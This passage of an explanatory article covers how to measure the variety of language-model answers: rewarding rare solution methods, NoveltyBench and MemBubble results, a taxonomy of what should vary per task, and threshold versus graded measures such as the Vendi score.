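| Data structure | 10.0% | 23.3% | 79.6% |

When it has to avoid repeats, the model comes fairly close to the human result for paradigms but stays far behind for data structures. So whether models lack variety depends partly on which differences count. Naming an approach in the prompt has a limited effect. When the prompt named a paradigm that a model didn't normally use for the problem, the share of solutions that used it rose from 15.4 to 34.7 per cent.

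### Rewarding rare methods

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on correctness, the model can settle on one reliable method and stop trying others. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counters this by giving more weight to correct solutions whose method is rare.

For each problem, the model writes eight solutions, and a larger model, acting as an LLM judge, groups them by method. The judge's instructions for mathematics are to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct, ignoring differences in sub-steps or implementation. The physics instructions also say that a different choice of coordinates or a rearranged equation doesn't count as a different method. An example in them sorts solutions into three groups, which use conservation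 of energy, Newton's second law, and the Lagrangian (a more abstract description of motion).

The training method starts from a standard formula for how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt, and divides the result by a measure of how common the method is:

$$\text{advantage}_k = \frac{1}{f_k^{\,\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of attempt k (such as 1 if right and 0 if wrong), μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the problem, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The attempt's group has size $f_k$, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much rarity matters. If α is 0, rarity has no effect.

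Hu and colleagues explain the idea with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that apply the quadratic formula use the same method, even if one shows more arithmetic, while factoring into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different method. Suppose five of eight attempts use the formula, three of them correctly. Of the other three, one factors correctly, one correctly completes the square (rewrites the equation as (x − 2.5)² = 0.25), and one misreads a graph. Five attempts are right, so the mean is 0.625. With α = 1 and a separate group for each method, the advantages are as follows.

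| Attempt | Group size | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, right | 5 | 0.15 |
| Factoring, right | 1 | 0.77 |
| Completing the square, right | 1 | 0.77 |
| Formula, wrong | 5 | −0.26 |
| Graph, wrong | 1 | −1.29 |

It is debatable whether completing the square is a different method from using the quadratic formula. The formula comes from completing the square on a general equation, so one solution cites a result and the other derives it, as with the proofs in Lean. If the judge used broader groups and put both methods in one, that group would have six members. The same completing-the-square solution would then get a sixth of the reward, and its advantage would drop from 0.77 to 0.13.

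The formula has two less obvious effects. First, training penalizes a wrong attempt more if it uses a rare method than if it uses a common one. Second, when all eight attempts at a problem are right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the extra weight for rarity has no effect.

Hu and colleagues tested the training on mathematics, physics and medical questions. Their main measure is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over k up to a limit. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a limit of 64, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.160 after training with the weights for rarity. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, training raised the score from 0.112 to 0.138 with a limit of 64, but with a limit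 of 256 the score was 0.291 both before and after.

These scores measure correct answers, not methods. To count methods directly, the researchers collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, merged those with the same core idea, and checked by hand which ideas appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more ideas than the original on four problems and as many on the other 16. On a geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original found two. On a counting problem, it found three of the four, while the original found one. However, the researchers compared the trained model with the same model before this training, not with one given ordinary reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding rare methods and how much from extra training in general.

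## What if the user's purpose decides?

A student preparing for a mathematics competition may want all five ways of solving a geometry problem, but someone who only needs the length of one side has no use for a second way, however original it is. Under equivalence by purpose, two answers count as the same if the second adds nothing the user needs.

Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if and only if someone who has seen one would likely benefit from the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. Differences in style, tone or length usually don't count either, because the researchers think they are of little use to anyone.

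### From benefit to a score

The researchers' first measure is the distinct count. It gives a dull new answer as much credit as an excellent one, and the tenth new answer as much credit as the second. Their other measure, *utility*, allows for both quality and order. It assumes that the user reads the answers one at a time and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, which they call patience. The user therefore always sees the first answer, sees the second with probability p, and sees the third with probability p². These probabilities serve as weights, $w_i = p^{i-1}$, and the utility of k answers is a weighted average:

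$$\text{utility} = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + w_2 n_2 u_2 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer belongs to a new class and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A list therefore scores 10 if every answer is new and has a quality of 10.

Suppose someone asks what to cook for vegetarian friends and gets four suggestions: mushroom risotto (quality 8), lentil curry (7), risotto with mushrooms (8) and spinach pie (5). The third repeats the first. With a patience of 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, which add up to 2.952, and the utility is

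$$\frac{1 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 7 + 0.64 \times 0 + 0.512 \times 5}{2.952} = \frac{16.16}{2.952} \approx 5.47$$

If the third suggestion had been a new dish of the same quality, the score would have been 7.21. The score also depends on where the repeat appears. Moving it to the end of the list raises the score to 5.69, and moving it to second place lowers it to 5.09, although the distinct count stays at three.

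With a patience of zero, only the first answer matters, as in most tests of language models. Zhang and colleagues set patience to 0.8, so a user offered ten answers reads about 4.5 on average.

### Twenty models in 2025

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as requests to roll an imaginary die, name an African capital, tell a riddle or recommend a car. They took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o to pick out prompts that should draw varied answers. They sampled ten answers to every prompt from each of 20 models. A small classifier, which makes some mistakes, sorted the answers into classes, and a separate model scored each answer's quality.

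The table shows the average results for seven of the models.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

All these models are now long out of date, but at the time the leading commercial ones mostly repeated themselves. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly more. Smaller models tended to give more varied answers than larger ones from the same family, but not always. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.49 distinct answers, fewer than the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

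When the aim is to benefit the user, counting distinct answers isn't enough. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o, but its utility was lower because so many were poor.

People who rate variety may make a similar allowance for quality without being told to. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories, generated by three methods, for quality and diversity on scales from 1 to 5. One method, DDPO, did relatively worse on diversity with the human raters than with the automatic measure, and its average quality rating was only 1.79. The paper suggests that people may hesitate to call a set diverse when the stories are bad, even if they differ. Judging diversity this way makes sense for someone who wants a story to read.

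### Eight people and one model

The model generates each of the ten answers in this test without seeing the others. The distinct count therefore estimates how many different answers ten people would get if each asked the question once. It doesn't show whether the model could give one person ten different answers on request.

A second experiment comes closer to that. Zhang and colleagues took the 100 prompts they had written and collected eight answers to each from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, using several methods. Rewording the prompt each time helped only a little, as did a general instruction to be a "producer of unique answers". Asking for another answer while the model could still see the earlier ones, which Troshin and colleagues call iteration, worked better. With iteration, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0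 Pro scored higher than the writers on utility.

The human writers were eight of the researchers, who each answered every prompt once. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, though one was a 2025 model and so didn't fit the question. GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in five separately sampled answers. The researchers regard the variety in their own answers as a low estimate for people in general, since they all worked or studied at one institution.

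The match between models and people is less impressive than it sounds, because the models could see their earlier answers and the people couldn't see each other's. Two of the eight people named Maryam Mirzakhani as a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. They would presumably have avoided the repeat if they had worked from a shared list. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that when an instruction increases a model's variety, earlier comparisons can't show whether it has narrowed the gap with people, because the same instruction might have helped people just as much.

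That paper compares people and models in two studies of ideas for new products. It distinguishes variety between sessions from variety within a session. People's ideas vary between sessions because different people know different things. Within a session, both people and models lose variety when they get stuck on their first ideas. Having the model answer as various ordinary people addresses its lack of variety between sessions, and having it reason step by step addresses its tendency to get stuck. With both methods, the model's ideas were more varied than the human ones. However, the paper compares ideas by meaning, so the result doesn't show that a user would benefit from each extra idea.

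### Newer models under the same rule

*MemBubble*, from October 2026, applies the benefit rule to more recent models. It is mainly about memory, the stored information about a user that an assistant draws on in later conversations. Each of its 1,000 requests asks for one item, such as a puzzle or a programming language. The researchers sampled ten answers to each request, with and without memory, and had an LLM judge sort all ten into classes at once.

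| Model | Distinct answers in ten, no memory | Average with five memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 3.67 | 2.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 2.54 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 3.05 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 1.99 |

Even without memory, no model reached four distinct answers in ten. That is low, given that the researchers chose requests that draw varied answers. They kept a request only if five trial answers from GPT-5.6-Luna were varied enough, which in practice meant at least three distinct answers, none given more than twice. The prompts and the judge differ from those in *NoveltyBench*, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But Llama 3.3 70B was scored on both tests, and its scores of 2.49 and 2.82 suggest that the scales are similar. If so, GPT-6-Sol repeats itself somewhat less than GPT-4o did,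 but still a great deal.

Memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25 per cent on average. In one case, a user had told an assistant that the American jazz guitarist Pat Metheny had opened new musical horizons for her. The test request was to name one musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6-Luna named four different musicians in ten answers. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny all ten times.

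This user already knew about Metheny, so almost any other name would probably have been more useful to her. The distinct count can't reflect this, because the rule compares answers only with each other and not with what she knew.

The judge also ignored which country Metheny was meant to represent, because the request was for a musician. With one memory system, six answers had him representing the United States and four France. Someone compiling a list of musicians would treat these as the same answer, but for someone organising the French evening, the four that name France are mistakes.

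### What should vary in each kind of task

The benefit rule doesn't specify what kind of difference benefits a user. Jain and colleagues try to specify it with a taxonomy of eight kinds of task, last revised in April 2026. The table uses their examples, some shortened. Its last column is partly inferred from the instructions they wrote for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Example | What should vary | What should stay fixed |
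|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award? | Nothing, except perhaps wording | The answer |
| Several correct answers | Name a Harry Potter book. | The answer | Its correctness |
| Random choice | Pick a number between 1 and 100. | The option | The set of options |
| Problem with one solution | If 2⁸ = 4ˣ, what is x? | The strategy | The final answer |
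| Problem or design task with many solutions | Untangle a delicate necklace with items in a hotel room. | The solution or strategy | The limits set by the task |
| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | Support from credible references |
| Creative writing | Write a four-line love poem. | Tone, genre, theme, structure and so on | The form requested |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint | Whatever the request specifies |

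For the equation, one sampled solution rewrites 4 as 2², which gives 8 = 2x, and another takes logarithms of both sides. Both conclude that x = 4, but they count as different because their strategies differ. For the award, one sampled answer was Apache Hadoop and another was Eclipse. The model would score higher for this variety under a measure of meaning, but at most one of the two answers can be right.

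The taxonomy therefore uses several of the relations from earlier sections. It compares the strategies for the equation by structure and the answers about Harry Potter books by meaning. The relation depends on the user's purpose, and the kind of task is a clue to that purpose.

### What people count as different

To test the taxonomy, Jain and colleagues had 22 professional data labellers judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers. Half of the labellers decided whether a user would likely find the two answers meaningfully different. The other half did the same but also saw the taxonomy's definition for that kind of task. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so the taxonomy largely agrees with the distinctions people make without it. The researchers left out mathematics problems, one of the eight kinds of task, because several labellers said they couldn't follow the solutions. The result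 therefore doesn't show whether people agree that a new strategy makes a new answer.

The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the majority vote of the labellers who hadn't seen the taxonomy. The vocabulary measure is the share of words that two answers don't have in common, and the embedding measure is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The taxonomy-guided judges are three large language models that were given the definition for each kind of task. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the measure and the labellers rank the pairs in the same order and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

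| Measure | All pairs | Several correct answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Embedding | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| *NoveltyBench* classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Taxonomy-guided judges | 0.90–0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.87 |

These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives slightly different ones: 0.67 for vocabulary, 0.81 for embeddings and 0.93 for the taxonomy-guided judges.

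The classifier trained on the benefit rule did no better overall than counting shared words. The problem may be the classifier rather than the rule, since the labellers judged by much the same rule and largely agreed with each other. The results for each kind of task rest on only 15 pairs, so a few odd judgements could change them a lot.

The guided judges have a clear advantage on tasks with definite answers, but not on creative writing, where embeddings did better than two of the three judges. The study also didn't test the same large models as judges *without* the taxonomy, so some of the guided judges' lead over the small *NoveltyBench* classifier may come from using much more capable models.

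### Replacing the word "different"

If the taxonomy captures what users want, telling the model what should vary for each kind of task should also help. Jain and colleagues tried this with 344 prompts and five models, collecting five answers to each prompt. In the general version, they asked for a "different response" after each answer. In the task-specific version, the model first classified the task, and each follow-up request then named what should vary, such as the viewpoint or perspective for advice.

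The results below are for Claude 4 Sonnet with its earlier answers in context. The three taxonomy-guided judges counted the distinct answers and used a checklist written for each prompt to score quality from 1 to 5.

| Kind of task | Distinct answers in five: general → task-specific | Quality: general → task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.60 → 1.08 | 3.19 → 3.14 |
| Several correct answers | 5.00 → 5.00 | 4.63 → 4.62 |
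| Random choice | 4.93 → 5.00 | 4.33 → 4.52 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.38 → 2.49 | 4.30 → 3.94 |
| Problem with many solutions | 4.02 → 4.94 | 4.59 → 4.22 |
| Encyclopaedia question | 1.57 → 3.13 | 4.36 → 4.16 |
| Creative writing | 2.98 → 4.62 | 4.72 → 4.53 |
| Advice or opinion | 2.98 → 4.11 | 4.70 → 4.38 |

The first row covers questions with one correct answer, so the ideal count is one. When the researchers asked for a "different response", the model sometimes changed its answer. The task-specific request mostly prevented this. The effect was larger for GPT-4o, whose count fell from 2.19 to 1.06.

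When the answer itself should vary, as with Harry Potter books, the word "different" was already clear enough. The largest relative gains came on encyclopaedia questions and on problems with a single solution, where the word doesn't specify what should change. GPT-4o gained little on the single-solution problems, going from 1.24 to 1.31 strategies, so it seems to have lacked either other strategies or the ability to carry them out.

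The judges used the same definitions as the task-specific requests, so a model told to change the viewpoint did well with a judge that looked for changes of viewpoint. The gains therefore show that models can follow the more precise request, and the user study gives some reason to think people would notice the difference. Neither experiment tested whether anyone got more use out of the answers.

Jain and colleagues describe the loss in quality as negligible for GPT-4o and small for the other models, but this may understate it. Claude's scores fell by more than 0.3 on three of the eight kinds of task. When GPT-4o had to put all five answers in one reply, its score on problems with many solutions was 3.66 with the task-specific request and 4.01 with the general one, compared with 4.66 for separately sampled answers. Length may explain part of this, since all five answers had to fit within a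 limit that otherwise applied to one. But a later answer may also be worse because the model has already used its best idea, in which case some loss is unavoidable when the five answers have to be different.

### Five presents or two

Both the benefit rule and the taxonomy refer to "a user", as if all users were alike. Suppose someone asks for five different presents for a friend who has taken up stargazing, and a model suggests these:

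1. a planisphere, which is a cardboard star chart with a turning disc
2. a star atlas
3. a year's subscription to a stargazing app
4. a wall map of the constellations
5. a pair of binoculars

A buyer who knows nothing about astronomy has probably never heard of a planisphere and might not have thought of an atlas or an app. Every item is a new possibility for this buyer, so the list contains five different answers.

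An experienced astronomer who reads "planisphere" will think of the atlas, the app and the map without help. All four show where the stars are, and one of them is enough for a beginner. Only the binoculars let the friend see more of the sky, so for the astronomer the list contains two different answers.

| Buyer | Classes | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| Novice looking for ideas | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 5 |
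| Astronomer who wants presents that do different jobs | 1, 2, 3, 4 / 5 | 2 |
| Relative abroad, choosing between post and email | 1, 2, 4, 5 / 3 | 2 |

The relative abroad also has two options, but they differ from the astronomer's. A star atlas and binoculars would satisfy the astronomer's request for two different presents but not the relative's.

Expertise can also make the relation finer. If the list had been five telescope eyepieces with different magnifications, the novice might have counted them as one present, while the astronomer counted five. Making a checker uniformly stricter or more lenient therefore can't correct for expertise.

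In practice, someone else decides, based on their idea of a typical user. According to the list of contributions in *NoveltyBench*, one researcher was responsible for labelling the pairs of answers used to train the classifier. For *MemBubble*, two experienced annotators each sorted 100 sets of ten answers into groups by the benefit rule. Their agreement was good but not perfect, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 is what chance would produce. Both annotators were imagining a user, and real users with different needs could easily disagree more.

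Some users may not want variety. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep naming the same one, while a crowd will name many. They leave open which a model should imitate. A buyer who wants to see what is available would prefer the crowd's range of answers, but one who wants a firm recommendation would prefer the single person's consistent answer.

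### What a stated purpose leaves open

A simple reply is that the person asking should state the purpose. If the astronomer asks for "presents that each do a different job for a stargazer", a second star chart doesn't count as different. The relative can ask for one present to post and one to email. Once the purpose is fixed, it doesn't matter that other people have other purposes, just as one map can be right for a driver and another for a hiker.

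Letting the user's purpose decide works for many requests, and the task-specific requests are evidence that even a short statement of what should vary helps. But a purpose can determine which kind of difference matters without determining how large the difference has to be. If a user wants instruments that do different jobs, for example, it's unclear whether binoculars and a small telescope qualify, because both make faint things visible but only the telescope shows Saturn's rings.

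The labellers in Jain and colleagues' study had the same difficulty. On creative writing, their agreement beyond chance was 0.26 without the taxonomy's definition and 0.33 with it, where 1 would be perfect. The definition lists tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure, but a labeller still has to decide whether two love poems with different images and the same tone are different enough. On advice and opinions, agreement was lower with the definition (0.49) than without it (0.70). Each category had 15 pairs, so these changes may be noise, but there is little sign that telling labellers how answers should differ made them agree.

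The kind of task can also be a poor guide to the purpose. Jain and colleagues class requests for presents as advice, where the viewpoint should vary. Two of their sampled suggestions for a friend's 25th birthday are a cooking class and a star map for the day the friend was born. These are clearly different presents, but they don't obviously express different viewpoints. The researchers acknowledge that a request may fit several categories or none. Practical guidance, for instance, could count as a problem with many solutions or as advice. They also cite a request to rephrase "The government should do more" in a few words. It looks open-ended, but a faithful paraphrase has to keep the meaning, which leaves little room for useful variety.

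People with the same purpose may differ in what they already know. The novice and the astronomer could both want to help a friend find constellations, but only the novice would benefit from hearing about all four kinds of chart. To determine which answers count as different, users would have to say what they know as well as what they want.

A user's knowledge also changes as they read the list. Suppose the first suggestion is binoculars, the second is a star atlas and the third is a set containing both. Someone who had seen only one of the first two could benefit from the third, so a pairwise comparison would count the set as a new answer, and the utility formula would give it full credit for its quality. But a buyer who has read both earlier suggestions can already put the set together. The benefit of an answer depends on all the answers before it, and a rule that compares two answers at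 a time can't capture that.

Finally, people often ask for several options because they haven't yet decided what they need. A buyer who doesn't know whether the friend would rather have a chart or binoculars can't ask for presents that differ in the right way, and may not realize there is a choice until they read a list that includes both.

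## What if likeness is a matter of degree?

Binoculars and a small telescope do partly the same job, and stating the present's purpose doesn't settle whether they count as the same present. Most answers are also partly alike, whether people compare their wording, meaning or method. To count distinct answers, a checker has to turn each degree of likeness into a yes or a no. Many of these yes-or-no tests are not equivalence relations, so they don't sort the answers into classes on their own.

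### Close to both, but not to each other

Transitivity fails for the three replies about getting to York. At a similarity threshold of 0.65, "Take the train" matches both "Go by rail" and "Take the 9:40 train", but those two don't match each other.

Suppose the checker goes through the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing class, and starts a new class if none matches. If "Take the train" comes first, "Go by rail" and "Take the 9:40 train" both join it, and the distinct count is one. If the order is "Go by rail", "Take the train", "Take the 9:40 train", the second answer joins the first, but the third doesn't match "Go by rail" and starts its own class, so the count is two even though the answers and the threshold are the same.

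There are six possible orders, and the effect of order depends on the rule for joining a class.

| A new answer joins a class if … | Distinct count |
|---|---|
| the first member matches | 1 in two orders, 2 in the other four |
| a randomly chosen member matches | 2 in two orders, 1 or 2 by chance in the other four |
| any member matches (merging classes that it links) | 1 |
| every member matches | 2 |

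Statisticians call the "any member" rule *single linkage* and the "every member" rule *complete linkage*. Single linkage can put very different answers in one class if enough intermediate answers connect them, just as the small changes to M connected quicksort with insertion sort. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for spotting unreliable answers to questions about images, forms its embedding-based classes from such chains.

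Chains are safe when every link is a true equivalence. *NoTB* (2026) links two chip designs only if a verification tool proves that they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. If X is equivalent to Y, and Y to Z, then X and Z are equivalent too, so merging them can't introduce an error. *NoTB* doesn't link two designs when the tool reaches no conclusion.

### Other ways to lose transitivity

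In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues use the random-member rule, so the same ten answers in the same order could get different counts on two runs. They compare answers with a trained classifier instead of a cosine threshold. The classifier agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 test pairs, and its mistakes may be inconsistent with one another. If every comparison had an independent 21 per cent chance of being wrong, ten equivalent answers would fall into about two classes on average, and ten different answers into only about five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 classes and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, both outside that range, so the real errors must be less random than this and probably affect mostly borderline pairs.

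Tolerance for small differences has the same effect as a threshold. Bouchard and colleagues told their LLM judge to treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but also to accept "minor variations in edge case handling". A judge could then count functions A and E, which differ only on an empty list, as the same. Several minor variations in a row could add up to a major one.

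They also tested how much order matters by shuffling the ten sampled programs for each problem and repeating the whole procedure ten times, using 100 problems in each of four combinations of model and language. Functional entropy's success at telling right programs from wrong ones changed little, ranging from 0.89 to 0.94 in the least stable combination. A score that doesn't use classes, and so can't depend on order, varied by up to 0.06 because the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on the same pair. Order therefore seems to matter little for detecting errors across many problems. But the test doesn't show how often the number of classes changed for a single problem, which is what matters to someone who asked for five different programs.

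A definition that offers alternatives can also break transitivity. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, used a language model to group answers that share a "core clinical idea", such as the same diagnosis or the same treatment. Three answers might be asthma treated with inhaled steroids, asthma treated with salbutamol, and emphysema treated with salbutamol. The second shares a diagnosis with the first and a treatment with the third, but the first and third share neither. The model sorts all the answers at once, so it always returns separate groups, but the definition doesn't determine which group the second answer belongs in. The paper acknowledges that several groupings may be valid.

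### When one answer covers another

Someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. One answer is "Sprinkle salt on it." Another is "Blot it, sprinkle salt on it, then soak it in cold water." The long answer can still help a person who has read the short one, but not the other way around.

The benefit rule in *NoveltyBench* doesn't specify which of the two answers the user has seen first. If the checker tests whether each new answer would benefit someone who has read the earlier ones, these two count as two distinct answers when the short one comes first, but only one when the long one does. This test may accurately describe what a reader gains from a list, but it isn't symmetric, so it isn't an equivalence relation.

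There are two simple ways to make the rule symmetric:

- *Count answers as the same only if neither adds anything to the other.* The short and long answers are then different in either order. So is a copy of the long answer with one more step. Kuhn and colleagues make the same choice for meaning when they require entailment in both directions.
- *Count answers as the same if at least one adds nothing to the other.* The short and long answers are then the same in either order, but transitivity fails, as it does for the relaxed entailment test that Farquhar and colleagues used. The long answer also matches "Soak it in cold water", which doesn't match "Sprinkle salt on it".

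### Getting a stable count

Comparing answers in a fixed order makes the count of distinct classes repeatable. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) starts with the most probable answer and compares each later one with the most probable member of every class. According to the paper, this method assumes transitivity within a class and needs far fewer comparisons than checking every pair. The paper also produces a coarser grouping by linking classes whenever a more generous estimate of equivalence allows it, so borderline cases show up as a difference between the two counts.

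Another fixed order starts with the answer that has the most matches. *Efficient Clustering with Quality Guardrails for LLM-based Recommender Systems at Industry Scale* (2026) describes a tool in the software library SentenceTransformers that works this way. For every item, the tool collects all the items above the threshold, then keeps the largest groups and removes overlaps. In the York example, it would start with "Take the train" and find one class. By default, it drops items whose groups are too small. That setting would be a mistake when counting distinct answers, because it would leave out an answer unlike all the others.

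Requiring every member of a class to match prevents chains, but the number of classes can still depend on the order in which items are sorted. Suppose two trains count as the same if they leave no more than 20 minutes apart, and a list has trains at 9:00, 9:20, 9:40 and 10:00. In timetable order, they form two classes of two trains each. If the 9:20 and the 9:40 come first, they form a class that neither of the others can join, and the count is three.

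Comparing each answer with an agreed set of reference answers removes the problem, because having the same label is always an equivalence relation. If the references for York are train, coach, car and plane, and each reply gets the label of the nearest one, all three replies get "train" in any order. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) describes a similar measure for image generators, in which a classifier labels every image and the score is the number of different labels. But somebody has to write the list of references, and an idea that nobody foresaw has no label of its own. Putting all such ideas in an "other" class would count them as one answer, although they may be just what the person asking hoped for.

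You can also count different answers without sorting them into classes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, discuss a measure called #Circles, which is the size of the largest group of answers in which every pair is further apart than a threshold. It is two for the York replies, because "Go by rail" and "Take the 9:40 train" don't match, and it is also two for the four trains. The order of the answers doesn't affect the result. The calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large set, but ten answers form only 1,023 groups, which a computer can check quickly.

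Even this is more than a request for exactly five answers requires. The list passes if none of its ten pairs match. That check doesn't depend on transitivity or, if the test is symmetric, on order. Order matters when the list fails and the checker must report *how many* answers are distinct, or when it counts the distinct answers in a longer list.

### Effective answers

The alternative is to keep the degrees and report a number that need not be whole. The *Vendi score*, which Jangra and Muresan used to compare sets of programs, starts from a table of similarities, the matrix K. It has a row and a column for each of the n answers, and every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. The next step is to divide K by n and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. (An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some list of numbers, leaving the list otherwise unchanged.) If the similarity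 function meets a technical condition that rules out negative eigenvalues, they add up to one, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two answers with similarity s, the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & s \\ s & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix multiplies the list (1, 1) by (1 + s)/2 and the list (1, −1) by (1 − s)/2, so these are its eigenvalues. With a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.199, and the score is about 1.22. With a similarity of 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. The score ranges from 1 for identical answers to 2 for completely unlike ones.

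If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate classes, the non-zero eigenvalues are the classes' shares of the answers. The score then equals the Hill–Shannon diversity that Wright and colleagues calculated for claims, so it also reflects how evenly the answers are spread over the classes.

The person measuring still has to choose the similarity function, and can combine several. In the earlier example, functions A and E share a method, and A and C behave alike on an empty list. Together, A, C and E score 1.89 if similarity is judged by method alone or by behaviour alone. They score 2.49 if method and behaviour each contribute half of the similarity, because the score then reflects both kinds of difference. Equal weights are only one possible choice.

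### From species to answers

The idea of an effective number comes from ecology. A wood with 90 oaks and 10 birches has two species, but it is less diverse than a wood with 50 of each. *Hill numbers*, which Friedman and Dieng trace to a 1973 paper by Hill, express this as a number of equally common species. If $p_i$ is the share of species i, the Hill number of order q is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

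For the wood with 90 oaks, order 0 gives 2, the number of species. At order 1 the formula divides by zero, but its value approaches the exponential of the entropy, 1.38, as q approaches 1. Order 2 gives 1.22. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls the order q a "viewpoint parameter" because it sets how much rare species count.

*How to partition diversity* (2014) credits the ecologist Jost with arguing convincingly that diversity measures should always be effective numbers, because effective numbers behave intuitively. For example, when the number of equally common, completely unlike kinds doubles from two to four and then to eight, the Vendi score also doubles each time. The average dissimilarity rises by less each time, from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

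Hill numbers treat two kinds of oak as no more alike than an oak and a mushroom. Leinster and Cobbold introduced a measure that includes similarities between species. *Spread* (2012) notes that this measure reduces to the Hill numbers when all species are completely dissimilar. The Vendi score also adds similarity to the Hill number of order 1, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to the other orders.

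These measures can disagree widely even when they use the same similarities. Leinster and Cobbold's measure starts from each answer's average similarity to the whole set, including itself. If all answers are equally common and have the same average, the effective number is one divided by that average, whatever the measure's order. The table applies the measures to ten answers where every pair has a similarity of 0.5.

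| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of classes, threshold 0.6 | 10 |
| Vendi score | 5.35 |
| Vendi score of order 2 | 3.08 |
| Leinster and Cobbold's measure | 1.82 |
| Number of classes, threshold 0.4 | 1 |

A measure of degree needs no threshold, but somebody still has to choose the formula, and in this example that choice changes the result almost threefold. Adding more answers with the same similarity would keep raising the Vendi score, but Leinster and Cobbold's measure would never reach two.

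### A degree or a verdict

Degrees of likeness work well when nobody has to decide whether two answers count as different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy treats "apple" as being as different from "granny smith" as it is from "house". Their measure applies the entropy behind the Vendi score to graded similarities, so a model whose answers vary between two kinds of apple is rated less uncertain than one whose answers vary between an apple and a house. They prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure, which did better overall at predicting which answers were unreliable, a task that only requires it to rank answers.

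The Vendi score can't determine whether a request for five different answers has been met. Five answers score five only if every pair has zero similarity, which is unlikely for replies to the same question. Any lower pass mark is another threshold, this time on the total, and it can accept a list that contains a repeat while rejecting one that doesn't. Four completely different answers plus a copy of one of them score 3.79, while five answers that are all half alike score 3.41, although none repeats another. Any pass mark low enough to accept the second list also accepts the first.

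Slight differences can also add up. If someone asks for at least five different ideas, the ten half-alike answers in the table pass with a score of 5.35. Even when every pair has a similarity of 0.8, about 265 answers will reach a score of five.

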